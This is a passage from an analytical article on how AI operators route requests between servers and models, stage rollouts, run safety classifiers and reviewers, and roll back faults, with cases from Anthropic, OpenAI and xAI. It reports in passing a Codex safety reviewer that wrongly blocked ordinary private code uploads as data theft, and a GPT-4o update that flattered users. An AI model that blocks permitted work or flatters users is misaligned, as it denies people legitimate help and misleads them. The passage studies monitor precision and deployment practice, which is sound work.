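Operators have good reason to route this way, because it lets them reuse earlier computation. Alibaba's router gives priority to servers that have already stored computation for the beginning of a prompt, and Guo and colleagues report that up to 80–90% of this computation could be reused in three of the company's applications. Anthropic doesn't give its reason, but this routing would also allow reuse in long conversations with Claude.

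If 1,000 people each sent 20 requests, a misrouting rate of 0.8% would send 160 requests to the wrong servers. With a router that chose a server afresh for every request, about 150 people would get a misrouted answer, nearly all of them just one. Few would notice, since even a healthy model fails two of each person's 20 requests in this example. With perfectly sticky routing, eight people would get all 160 misrouted answers, and the model would fail eight of each person's 20 requests. Those eight people would say that Claude had become much worse, while the other 992 would say that nothing had changed.

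If 16% of traffic were misrouted, perfectly sticky routing would affect 160 people in this example, while routing each request independently would affect about 970. Anthropic's actual routing was somewhere in between. The company's figure of 30% of Claude Code users includes anyone who had at least one message misrouted, so it doesn't show how many people had a persistently worse assistant.

Engineers who tried to reproduce a complaint faced the same problem. If the router sent a tester's session to a correct server, Claude would probably work well for the whole session. When only 0.8% of requests went wrong, the tester would need dozens of new sessions to have a good chance of reaching a bad server. Because stickiness tends to make the answers within a conversation all good or all bad, a thousand answers from ten conversations also contain much less information about a routing fault than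 a thousand answers from a thousand conversations.

### What Anthropic's checks missed

Before these incidents, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, measured performance, had engineers do spot checks, and deployed changes to small canary groups first. It hasn't said how long the canaries ran, how large they were, or which measurements could stop a rollout. It also hasn't said whether the load-balancing change of 29 August went through a canary.

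Anthropic gives several reasons why it took so long to find the faults. Its evaluations were noisy and did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For instance, a coding agent that writes a line with a stray character may run the program, read the error message and correct the line. An evaluation that checks only the finished program records a success, even though the user saw the error and paid for the extra tokens. Counting the failed attempts before each answer would make such an evaluation more sensitive with little extra work.

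Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't see the examples they needed. These limits explain slow debugging better than slow detection, because a program can count strange characters, repeated text or short requests in the wrong pool without showing anyone a conversation.

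The remaining reason is that Anthropic had no clear way to match user reports with recent deployments. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but the company didn't immediately connect the two because the change seemed ordinary. The three bugs made matching harder because they produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. Still, a list of every change in the previous 48 hours, including routine ones, would have been a good place to start.

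Anthropic announced three improvements. It developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions of its serving code from broken ones. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It had previously run them regularly, but evidently not in a way that caught the misrouting. It also said it would build tools to help engineers investigate users' reports without weakening privacy.

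Continuous evaluation in production is the most useful of these measures against a routing fault, provided that the test requests go through the same router as everyone else's, start many separate sessions, and each response is logged with the server that produced it. Without that log, the dilution shown in the table would hide a small fault from the new evaluations too. The list does not include a promise to roll changes out more slowly. Anthropic promised that only in April 2026, after the faults in Claude Code, and only for changes that could trade off against intelligence, which might not seem to include a load-balancing change.

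### Did Anthropic lower quality when demand was high?

Many users suspected that Anthropic had made Claude worse on purpose to save computing power. The blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) pointed out that the decline overlapped with new usage limits on 28 August and demanded the change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times. Users made similar accusations about OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, according to The Decoder.

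The suspicion had some basis. According to InfoQ, Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, wrote on LinkedIn that the company had already faced "capacity and reliability problems throughout much of July and August". Two of the three bugs also involved optimisations meant to make the servers faster. Anthropic's early communication understated the problem too. In its status notice of 9 September, Anthropic referred to "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, but in its postmortem eight days later it gave a peak of 16%.

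Anthropic has denied the accusation twice. In the status notice, it said it never "intentionally" degrades quality because of demand. In the postmortem, it wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." It also published most of the routing percentages and rollout dates that the blogger had asked for, but not the logs. Kellogg appreciated the detail but thought users deserved more.

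The published facts fit accidental faults better than a policy of saving computation at busy times. Each bug began with a particular deployment, and two affected only TPU servers. The worst hour of misrouting fell on a Sunday, when work-related use is usually lower. But all these facts come from Anthropic, and they cover only the faults it found.

Independent studies have not settled whether companies do this. For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months. They attributed about 20% of the variation in its average score to daily and weekly cycles, which together moved the score by up to 14 points out of 100. They suggest server load as a possible cause but don't claim to have shown it.

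Their evidence for the cycles is weak. They checked about 88 possible frequencies, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, so chance alone would produce about four significant results. They found six, none at exactly 24 hours. They also used only one question. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports a five-day test of GPT-4.1 in which responses were faster at the weekend, presumably because of lower load, but average performance was roughly stable. That test was too short to rule out a small effect, and neither study involved Claude.

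Anthropic could run a much better test by reserving a few servers with the same model snapshot and keeping them lightly loaded. It would send the same 2,000 tasks to these servers and through the normal router, at the quietest and busiest hours of several weeks. If the two runs disagree on 10% of tasks, 2,000 tasks are about enough to detect a two-point drop on a single day. A drop that appeared only at busy hours and only on the normal servers would show that load affects quality.

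Worse answers at peak times would not show that anyone had decided to lower quality. The approximate search failed only with certain batch sizes, and busy servers usually process larger batches, so a bug like this can cause the same pattern by accident. To tell whether the drop was deliberate, an investigator would need the routing rules and a log of the model, numerical precision and reasoning effort used for each request. If any of those three settings changed automatically when load rose, Anthropic's denial that it lowers quality under load would be false.

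Outsiders can't run this comparison on Claude, because they don't have its weights and can't reserve a server free of other users' traffic. They can detect a change, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) did by querying 189 model services every hour, but an auditor would need access to Anthropic's systems to find out why it happened.

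## Routing by difficulty: ChatGPT's GPT-5 router

OpenAI launched a router with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. For each message in ChatGPT, it chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before it answers. This choice was meant to affect the answer, whereas Anthropic's router was supposed to pick a server without affecting it. With a router like OpenAI's, the operator can alter the quality, speed and cost of a product's answers by changing one number.

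### How a decision threshold works

Reasoning improves some answers much more than others. A model gains nothing from thinking for a minute about the capital of France, but it may need that minute to get a proof right. A difficulty router therefore estimates from the request how much more likely the slow model is to answer correctly. Call this estimated gain g. If a correct answer is worth V to the operator, the slow model costs an extra C in computation, and the wait costs W in users' patience, the slow model is worth using when

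g × V > C + W, or g > (C + W) / V.

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If V is 50 cents, C is 2 cents and W is 3 cents, the threshold is 0.10, so the router uses the slow model only when the expected gain exceeds ten percentage points. Nobody can look up V or W, so the threshold is partly a business decision.

In an invented example, an assistant receives 1,000 requests, of which 700 are simple, 200 moderate, 80 hard and 20 very hard. The fast model's error rates on these groups are 2%, 10%, 40% and 80%, and the slow model's are 1%, 4%, 15% and 30%. A fast answer costs 0.1 cents and takes 3 seconds, while a slow one costs 2 cents and takes 60 seconds.

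| Gain needed to use the slow model | Requests sent to it | Total cost | Average wait | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never use it | 0 | $1.00 | 3 seconds | 82 |
| 40 points | 20 | $1.38 | 4 seconds | 72 |
| 10 points | 100 | $2.90 | 9 seconds | 52 |
| 3 points | 300 | $6.70 | 20 seconds | 40 |
| Always use it | 1,000 | $20.00 | 60 seconds | 33 |

Both models stay the same throughout the table. Lowering the threshold from 40 points to 10 prevents 20 wrong answers at about 8 cents each. Lowering it again to 3 points prevents 12 more at about 32 cents each, but also makes 200 more requests take a full minute each.

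These figures assume that the router judges every request correctly. It could keep the 10-point threshold but mistake a quarter of the hard and very hard requests for simple ones, and send 25 simple ones to the slow model instead. The cost and average wait would stay the same, but wrong answers would rise from 52 to about 59. An operator that monitored only the slow model's share of traffic would still see 10%. To find the fault, the operator has to send a sample of requests to both models and grade both answers.

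The operator can easily use the same sample of graded pairs to test a new threshold before it affects any users. Since neither model changes, the operator can calculate what any threshold would have cost and how many errors it would have allowed. It needs an A/B test to find out how many people will give up rather than wait.

### What the GPT-5 router chose between

In its system card, OpenAI calls the fast model gpt-5-main and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking. They succeeded GPT-4o and the earlier reasoning model o3, respectively. The router chose between the two GPT-5 models based on features of the request, including whether the user explicitly asked for hard thinking.

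OpenAI's own tests suggest that the choice of model affected both accuracy and safety. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, answered 55% correctly without web access, and the fast model, gpt-5-main, answered 46%. OpenAI also tried known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. On prompts about non-violent crime, 6.6% of the fast model's answers were unsafe, compared with 0.5% of the reasoning model's.

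OpenAI trained the router on manual model switches, how often users preferred a response, and measured correctness. Only paying users had a model menu at launch, so manual switches probably provided little evidence of what free users needed. Preference ratings had misled OpenAI in April, when they favoured the flattering GPT-4o. Correctness is the most direct of these signals, but it is hard to measure for requests with no single right answer, such as requests for advice. In describing the router, OpenAI did not give the weights of these signals or the threshold. It said it planned to combine the fast and reasoning models into one "in the near future".

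### The failure on launch day

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-5 was "slowly rolling out" to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans on 7 August, with Enterprise and Edu to follow. The router failed the same day. Altman wrote on 8 August that the "autoswitcher" had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

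Altman didn't say what had broken. His description fits a router that sent hard questions to the fast model, as in the top row of the table. Paying users could avoid the problem by selecting GPT-5 Thinking from the menu. Free users had no menu, and asking the model to think hard presumably did little while the component that detected such requests was down.

If every request did go to the fast model, the share sent to gpt-5-thinking fell to zero, which a simple alarm could have detected within minutes. OpenAI already had automatic alarms for other faults. According to its *Model Release Notes*, in June 2025 it rolled back a new snapshot of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it, because monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags. Altman did not say how the company had noticed the router's failure.

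Altman also announced "interventions to how the decision boundary works" that should give people the right model more often. OpenAI was adjusting the threshold, or something close to it, within a day of launch and just after an outage. He didn't say whether more or fewer requests would go to the reasoning model, or whether anyone had tested the new boundary first. The router had just started working again, so users who found GPT-5 smarter that Friday couldn't tell whether the repair or the new boundary was responsible.

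Altman promised to make it easier to start the reasoning model by hand and to show more clearly which model was answering. By 12 August users could choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* objected that this only shifted the complexity back to users, who had to make up for the router's mistakes. OpenAI wrote in October that ChatGPT would continue to tell users which model was active "when asked", but users who didn't suspect a switch would have had no reason to ask.

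### The removal and return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT, it removed eight older models, including GPT-4o and o3. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, pointed out that people lost the old models as soon as their account received GPT-5, with no transition period. Developers kept access through the API.

Existing conversations moved to the nearest equivalent GPT-5 model. Chats with o3 reopened in GPT-5 Thinking, but chats with o4-mini reopened in ordinary GPT-5, although the system card names a small reasoning model as o4-mini's successor. The router could therefore now choose the model for someone who had deliberately picked a reasoning model.

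The loss of GPT-4o caused the most anger. One Reddit user quoted by Willison relied on it for creative collaboration, "emotional nuance" and roleplay, and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt their work. On 8 August, Altman said that GPT-4o would return for Plus users, and by 12 August it was back in the model menu for all paying users. He promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 15 days after announcing the date. Later that year, it gave GPT-4.5 users about a month's notice and o3 users 90 days' notice.

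Many things changed at once, so it's hard to say how much of the backlash was due to the router. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many critics blamed the router. But William Falcon, who runs the AI platform Lightning AI, told her that people were upset because GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4. The outage can't explain all the complaints, because it lasted only part of a day and they continued over the weekend.

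Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, had another explanation, which he could not confirm. He believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and joined their answers, which left subtle contradictions. OpenAI has not described its router as working this way. A conversation could also become inconsistent if one message went to the fast model and the next to the reasoning model.

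Altman admitted that OpenAI had expected "some bumpiness as we roll out so many things at once". If the company had kept the old models available for a few weeks, users could have gone back to them during the outage, and OpenAI could have distinguished complaints about the router from complaints about losing a favourite model.

### December 2025: no more switching for free users

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and ended automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. These users now got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI announced the change at the end of its notes on the new model and said the purpose was "to maximize choice".

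The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarises other possible reasons for the rollback, as reported by WIRED. Shortly after the launch, Altman had said that the router raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus users. OpenAI also doubled usage limits that week, which may partly explain the Plus figure. An unnamed source told WIRED that the router had reduced daily active users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI told the magazine that feedback suggested Free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for them once the technology improved.

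The argument about choice is weak because free users could already select Thinking by hand, so the change only removed an option. A setting to turn off switching would have given them more choice, and paying users got such a setting three months later. OpenAI's claim about feedback is more plausible, since people who dislike waiting may well come back less often, and it matches the source's account.

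Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* described the change as a way to save money. At the invented prices in the table, reducing the slow model's share of requests from 7% to 1% would cut the total cost by about half. OpenAI published no figures on costs, daily users or feedback, so outsiders can't tell which consideration mattered most.

None of these reasons concerns whether the router chose well. Daily visits measure how people react to waiting, and a user who gets a quick wrong answer may return the next day without noticing the mistake. A Thinking button is unlikely to replace the router for most free users, because fewer than 1% used reasoning models when they had to choose them. Free users may still have gotten some extra thinking automatically, if GPT-5.2 Instant kept the "light adaptive reasoning" for tougher questions that OpenAI had given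 GPT-5.1 Instant in November.

### 2026: one model with adjustable effort

Automatic switching became less prominent for paying users. In March 2026 OpenAI moved it from the main model menu to a configuration page, where it was on by default only for people whose last chat had used Auto. In June it became a setting that let Instant switch to Medium, the new name for standard thinking.

In August, almost exactly a year after the system card, OpenAI carried out its plan to combine the models. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that Plus and Pro users would get instant and reasoned answers from the same model, with a slider to set how much it thought. Free and Go users got a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a Think button that gave it more time.

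The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* complained that free users could no longer reach OpenAI's strongest reasoning models, and that many wouldn't realise it. OpenAI replied that Luna was better than the previous free default, GPT-5.5 Instant. Both points can be true. In OpenAI's internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with a factual error were 62% less common with Luna than with the old default, and 68% less common with Sol. By those figures, they were about 19% more common with Luna than with Sol.

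On 14 September 2026, OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro users worldwide, except when ChatGPT switches for safety reasons. OpenAI gave no explanation, and its notice did not mention Business, Enterprise or Edu accounts. Since August, the switch had changed only how long Sol thought, which users could set themselves. GPT-6 followed on 7 October, with Sol for most paid plans and Luna for Free and Go. By the end of that month, OpenAI had not announced a return of difficulty routing. GPT-6 can start answering while it continues to think, which may reduce the waiting that reportedly made the router unpopular.

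### What staging OpenAI documented

| Date | Change | Stages OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 and its router launch; eight models removed | Gradual release, with Enterprise and Edu later |
| 8 August 2025 | Decision boundary adjusted | None |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1, with routing through Auto | Paid users, then free and signed-out users; optional early access for Enterprise and Edu; GPT-5 kept for three months |
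| 11 December 2025 | Switching removed for Free and Go | None |
| 14 September 2026 | Switching retired for Plus and Pro | None |

The GPT-5.1 release corrected the worst mistake of August by letting users return to the previous models while they got used to the new ones. But releasing a change to one subscription plan after another is a poor substitute for a canary release. Paying and free users ask different questions and have different limits, so a difference between the groups may not be caused by the change. OpenAI described no measurement that would have stopped either rollout. On 8 August, Altman wrote about finishing the GPT-5 rollout and mentioned no pause, even though the router had failed the day before.

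OpenAI may have run unpublished tests. The early A/B test results it published for GPT-5 are about sycophancy, not the router's choices. In February 2026, OpenAI also said it bases changes to default thinking times on "ongoing experiments". The source's claim about daily users suggests somebody compared people with and without the router. When OpenAI removed automatic switching in December, it could have kept it for a random 5% of free users and graded a sample of answers from both groups. This would have shown how many fewer questions the faster service answered correctly.

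## Routing by risk: sending flagged requests to another model

OpenAI retired automatic switching for Plus and Pro users in September 2026, but ChatGPT can still change models for safety reasons. A safety router estimates how likely a conversation is to lead to harm, rather than how hard the question is. It can override the user's choice of model, so a user whose conversation is wrongly flagged may get a different model from the one they chose.

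### From a flag to a different model

A classifier reads the latest message, often with the earlier conversation, and gives it a risk score, for example between 0 and 1. As with the difficulty router, the operator sets a threshold, and the fallback model answers when the score exceeds it. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches more harmful requests but also diverts more harmless ones. Engineers measure the first effect with recall, the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, and the second with precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful.

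An operator may choose a fallback model because it handles flagged requests better or because it is less able to fulfill them. ChatGPT sends people in distress to a model that OpenAI considers more careful. Codex has sent suspected hacking requests to a model that is worse at hacking. If a request is flagged by mistake, a ChatGPT user may still get a good answer in an unfamiliar tone, but a programmer using Codex gets a weaker answer.

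Many operators also count flags for each account. After several flags in a short time, they may apply the check or the fallback to every request from that account, including requests that would not have been flagged on their own.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that the classifier flags 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the rest. By Bayes' rule,

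precision = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087.

Only about 9% of flagged requests are harmful. The classifier flags a small share of harmless requests, but there are 999 harmless requests for every harmful one.

| Harmful share of requests | Harmless requests flagged | Correct flags per million requests | Wrong flags per million requests | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
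| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |

The last row shows why an operator might use two classifiers in sequence. If one request in ten concerns computer security, and all the harmful ones do, a fast first classifier that filters out the other nine raises the harmful share from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A slower second classifier then checks the remaining requests. In practice, it will probably flag more than 1% of the harmless ones, because legitimate security work looks a lot like an attack.

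Counting flags by account reduces some errors and concentrates others. Suppose a rule restricts an account after three flags in one day, and a programmer sends 50 harmless requests a day. If each request has a 1% chance of triggering a flag, independently of the others, the rule restricts her on about 1.4% of days. A security engineer who sends the same number of harmless requests, each with a 10% chance of triggering a flag, would be restricted on about 89% of days. The overall rate of wrong flags can therefore be very low even when the product is nearly unusable for one profession.

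### ChatGPT and sensitive conversations, September 2025

OpenAI announced on 2 September 2025 that ChatGPT would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the person had selected. A week earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT had sued the company. OpenAI argued that reasoning models take more time to consider the context and follow safety guidelines more consistently. In its GPT-5 jailbreak tests, the reasoning model gave far fewer unsafe answers than the fast one, which supported the claim about safety guidelines, but the tests did not measure how well either model responds to someone in distress.

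In late September, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that the tone changed when they wrote about something emotional, and that ChatGPT showed GPT-5 as the model that had replied. Many were paying subscribers who had pressed OpenAI in August to bring GPT-4o back. They objected that OpenAI didn't notify them in the conversation or let them opt out, and that the router switched models for ordinary sadness or affection as well as for emergencies.

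Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied on X that OpenAI was testing the system before a wider rollout. He said that the system routed each message separately, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. By this account, OpenAI had staged the release to some degree, but it left users to find out for themselves that they were in the test. The small size of the test would also be little comfort to someone whose chatbot changed personality in the middle of a painful conversation.

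Within weeks, on 3 October, OpenAI began sending sensitive messages from GPT-4o users to the newly updated GPT-5 Instant instead of the reasoning model. It judged GPT-5 Instant to be as good on such conversations and quicker to answer. The complaint about being moved off GPT-4o still applied, because these messages were still going to a different model.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the switch to GPT-5.2

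OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability, a level that requires extra safeguards under the company's own rules. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level, but the model had passed all three relevant tests and OpenAI could not rule it out. According to OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety*, classifiers would look for signs of suspicious activity and route high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2.

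The monitor works in two steps. A fast classifier decides whether the text concerns cybersecurity, and OpenAI set its threshold to catch at least 90% of such text. A reasoning model then sorts the selected text into categories, from low-risk work through "high risk dual use", such as large-scale scanning, to plainly harmful actions. Flags also count as strikes against an account, and experts may review the serious cases.

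OpenAI tested the second step on difficult examples that experts had labelled, including borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version had missed.

| What the monitor examined | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

Roughly three out of four flagged responses were therefore false alarms. Live traffic contains fewer borderline cases than this test, which should raise precision, but probably also a much smaller share of harmful requests, which lowers it. The system card doesn't give the share of ordinary requests that the monitor wrongly flags, so nobody can calculate its precision in use. OpenAI acknowledged that it had put recall ahead of precision and that the safeguard would sometimes block low-risk work. It also said that false alarms fill the reviewers' queue and can delay the discovery of a real attacker.

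OpenAI expected the router to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but warned in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that security professionals might notice the effects while it calibrated the classifiers. They could regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity. OpenAI chose not to block security work outright because a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" can come from a defender or an attacker, which also makes such requests hard to classify.

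In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a question on Hacker News, a Codex subscriber reported that one week after launch the assistant suddenly became slower and felt "very different". The subscriber described turning on Codex's logs and finding that a GPT-5.2 snapshot had produced the answer, and said it happened again later, even after identity verification. We can't tell from one report how common this was, but the log entry is good evidence that it happened.

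Most users got no notice of a switch because, at that point, only an alpha (early test) version of the Codex command-line program displayed one. OpenAI said it would add the message to its other Codex apps "in the next few days", but the router was already live. A notice needs no calibration, so OpenAI could have shipped it before the router. Without one, a user who gets a weaker answer will naturally blame the new model, and engineers who read the complaint may look for a fault in the wrong place.

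It is still unclear how many people OpenAI wrongly diverted. In a Hacker News discussion started by usefulposter, one commenter wrote that a bug had wrongly flagged users and that OpenAI seemed to have fixed it, but gave no figures or dates. Another called it "stealing" to charge for one model and answer with a worse one. A user in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, complained that the company was "clawing back" access with false triggers. The posts show that people were angry, but readers can't tell from them which diversions came from a software bug and which were false alarms that OpenAI had accepted in advance. OpenAI could repair a bug, but to reduce the expected false alarms it would need a different threshold or a better classifier.

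### Checks, retries and refusals

For GPT-5.6, which arrived in Codex in July 2026, OpenAI replaced the hidden switch with a visible pause. When a request triggers a check, Codex tells the user that the answer may take longer. If the check passes, the answer continues; otherwise, the user sees "This content can't be shown". During the wait, Codex may offer a retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model to which these checks don't apply. OpenAI promises that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control", which addresses the main complaint from February. The promise doesn't cover any other router.

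In February, OpenAI also planned to move from checking whole accounts to checking single requests "in most cases", but it had only partly done so by GPT-5.6. If many of an account's recent requests look risky, OpenAI can still check every request from that account to the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, whatever the subject. OpenAI planned to extend this across products, so a day of security work in Codex could slow down unrelated requests in ChatGPT. The extra checks end after a period that depends on recent activity, and a thumbs-down on a wrongly blocked answer doesn't end them sooner.

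Developers who use the API get no fallback model. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may suspend access to the model and return an error with the code "cyber_policy". Developers can appeal if they need access back before a seven-day period ends. Unless a company labels each of its end users with an identifier, one person's suspicious traffic can cut off the whole organisation. The error is more disruptive than a quiet switch to a weaker model, but a program can detect it, log it and respond to it.

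Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which either block a request or pass it to a fallback model, combine elements of both designs. They also examine the files and web pages that reach the model, so an agent that reads more is more likely to trigger a false alarm. If each file had a 0.1% chance of triggering one, an agent that opened 200 files would trigger at least one in about 18% of sessions. The text that triggered the alarm may also stay in the history and go back to the classifier with the next request. An operator that tests a classifier only on single questions would miss this.

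### The review prompt that OpenAI withdrew in July 2026

Codex has another safeguard, an agent called auto-review or Guardian, that can fail in a similar way, although it doesn't choose the model. It examines certain actions before Codex carries them out. OpenAI designed it to stop Codex from, for example, sending private data to untrusted destinations, and its written policy is public. Routine actions inside Codex's sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works, don't go through this review.

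In *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, Vaughan reports that OpenAI released version 0.144.0 of the Codex command-line program on 9 July 2026 with a new prompt for this reviewer, and that the reviewer treated ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. The error is understandable, since such an upload does send private data to an outside server, and only the destination makes it harmless. Four days later OpenAI released version 0.144.2 and, in a release note Vaughan quotes, said it had restored the earlier policy "after rolling back a prompting regression". The note supports the rollback, but Vaughan's description of the false alarms as catastrophic is harder to assess because he gives no count of affected actions.

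Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026) records that the release mainly moved a version labelled "alpha.4" to the stable channel. If that alpha already contained the new prompt, people had used it before the general release and the problem still reached the stable version. Perhaps too few of them uploaded code through the reviewer, or nobody compared how often the old and new prompts refused an action. OpenAI could have compared the prompts by running both on the same few thousand recorded actions and reading the cases where the decisions differed.

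### Should an operator stage a safeguard?

Teams stage a rollout on the assumption that the new version might be harmful and the old one is tolerable. When the new version adds a safeguard, the old one may be the dangerous one. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, with the rates from the first example. A classifier on all traffic catches 950 harmful requests a day. On a 5% canary it catches about 48, so a three-day soak period lets through about 2,700 harmful requests that full deployment would have caught.

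The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, praised OpenAI for applying the stricter category when uncertain: "If you don't know that it isn't High, then it is High." That principle favours applying the safeguard to everyone from the first day, because an operator who waits for proof that a model can help with serious attacks may not get it until someone has used the model in one.

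This argument can hold despite false alarms. In the example, the classifier interrupts about 10.5 harmless requests for each harmful one it catches, so full deployment is worthwhile if stopping one harmful request prevents more harm than interrupting 10.5 harmless ones causes. That is clearly true when the harm is a break-in at a hospital and the interruption is a slower answer, but it may not be when most of the harmful requests are minor and the interruption leaves a whole company without access for a week.

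The reason to release a safeguard in stages is that it may have unexpected faults. If a bug raised the rate of wrong flags from 1% to 10%, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones would rise from 10.5 to 105, and a safeguard released to everyone at once would interrupt nearly 100,000 harmless requests in a day. A 5% canary would limit the damage. It would also allow precision to be measured quickly. At the 1% rate, the canary would produce about 550 flags a day, and reviewers could estimate precision to within about four percentage points by reading 200 of them. Recall would be much harder to estimate, because the classifier would miss only two or three harmful requests a day, among more than 49,000 unflagged ones.

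Operators can run the classifier on all traffic for a few days without acting on its flags, and read a sample of the flagged requests. This way, they don't have to choose between protecting only 5% of users and risking a fault for all of them. Before a new model launches, they can run the trial on its predecessor's traffic, so it doesn't delay protection. Counting flags requires no human judgment, so an alarm could detect a tenfold rise within minutes of full deployment.

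An operator launching a new model can also release it in stages and apply the safeguard to everyone who has access. OpenAI did some of this in February. Fortune (2026) reported that paid ChatGPT users could use GPT-5.3-Codex immediately, but OpenAI held back full API access, which would have let people automate the model at scale. This limited the possible misuse and the number of people exposed to an uncalibrated classifier. OpenAI could have gone further by starting with a small share of paid users, and by recording strikes without restricting accounts until it knew how often the strikes were wrong.

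OpenAI didn't have that option with ChatGPT in September 2025, because hundreds of millions of people were already using it. It had good reason to act quickly for users in danger, and a wrongly flagged user lost relatively little if the substitute model answered well. Releasing the routing immediately, with a notice on each switched answer, would have been easier to defend than testing it quietly.

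The July change to the Codex reviewer replaced a working safeguard, so a canary release would have left everyone else with the old reviewer. Updates like this can go through the same stages as any other prompt edit, unless the operator is closing a gap that attackers are already using.

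## Reversing a change, and what a rollback leaves behind

OpenAI replaced the faulty Codex reviewer prompt of July 2026 with the previous version. That works when the operator knows which change caused the fault and still has the old version. xAI seems not to have known yet what was causing Grok's faulty behavior when it switched Grok off on X on 8 July 2025.

### Four ways to undo a change

When the prompt is stored on the operator's server, editing it is the quickest repair and can reach everyone who uses that product within hours. The risk depends on whether the edit restores earlier text or adds new text. In February 2025, xAI deleted the line that protected Musk and Trump, which returned it to a prompt it had already run. Babuschkin said xAI did this "immediately" in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). OpenAI added new sentences about flattery to ChatGPT's prompt on a Sunday night, and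 it can't have had long to test them. Editing a product's prompt also doesn't help developers who use the same model through the API with their own prompts.

Restoring a setting or a route is less risky because the operator knows how the product behaved before, but it can still be slow. In September 2025, Anthropic took 12 days to finish releasing its routing fix on its own platform and Vertex AI, and two more days to finish on Amazon Bedrock.

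Returning to an earlier snapshot removes a fault that came from new training. The operator must have kept the old weights and must load them on enough servers to carry the traffic. On 29 April 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had finished the GPT-4o rollback for free users and would finish it for paying users "hopefully later today", in a post reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). For some hours, paying users were more likely than free users to get the flattering model. Restoring an older snapshot also restores its faults, as it did at OpenAI.

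Switching a product off stops the bad answers without anyone having to diagnose the fault, but users lose the good answers too. xAI limited the loss by disabling only the Grok bot on X, and says its other services kept running. According to Dataconomy (2025), the account returned on Saturday 12 July, about four days later. OpenAI could hardly have switched off ChatGPT for its 500 million weekly users over a fault that left most answers usable.

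An operator can also combine these methods. OpenAI's prompt edit reduced the flattery while the company prepared the slower rollback. But OpenAI had written the edit for the model it was about to withdraw, so it needed either to remove the edit after the rollback or to test it on the earlier model. OpenAI did not say which it did in either of its two statements.

### How long the reversals took

The table counts days from the start of each release. A first mitigation reduces the harm for at least some users, and a full reversal removes the faulty version or setting everywhere.

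| Change | Introduced | Days to first mitigation | Days to full reversal | When the operator noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok: revived instructions | 7 July 2025 | 0.7 (bot switched off) | 4–5 (bot back on X) | The next morning |
| ChatGPT: flattering GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | About 3 (prompt edit) | About 5 (earlier snapshot) | Within about 3 days |
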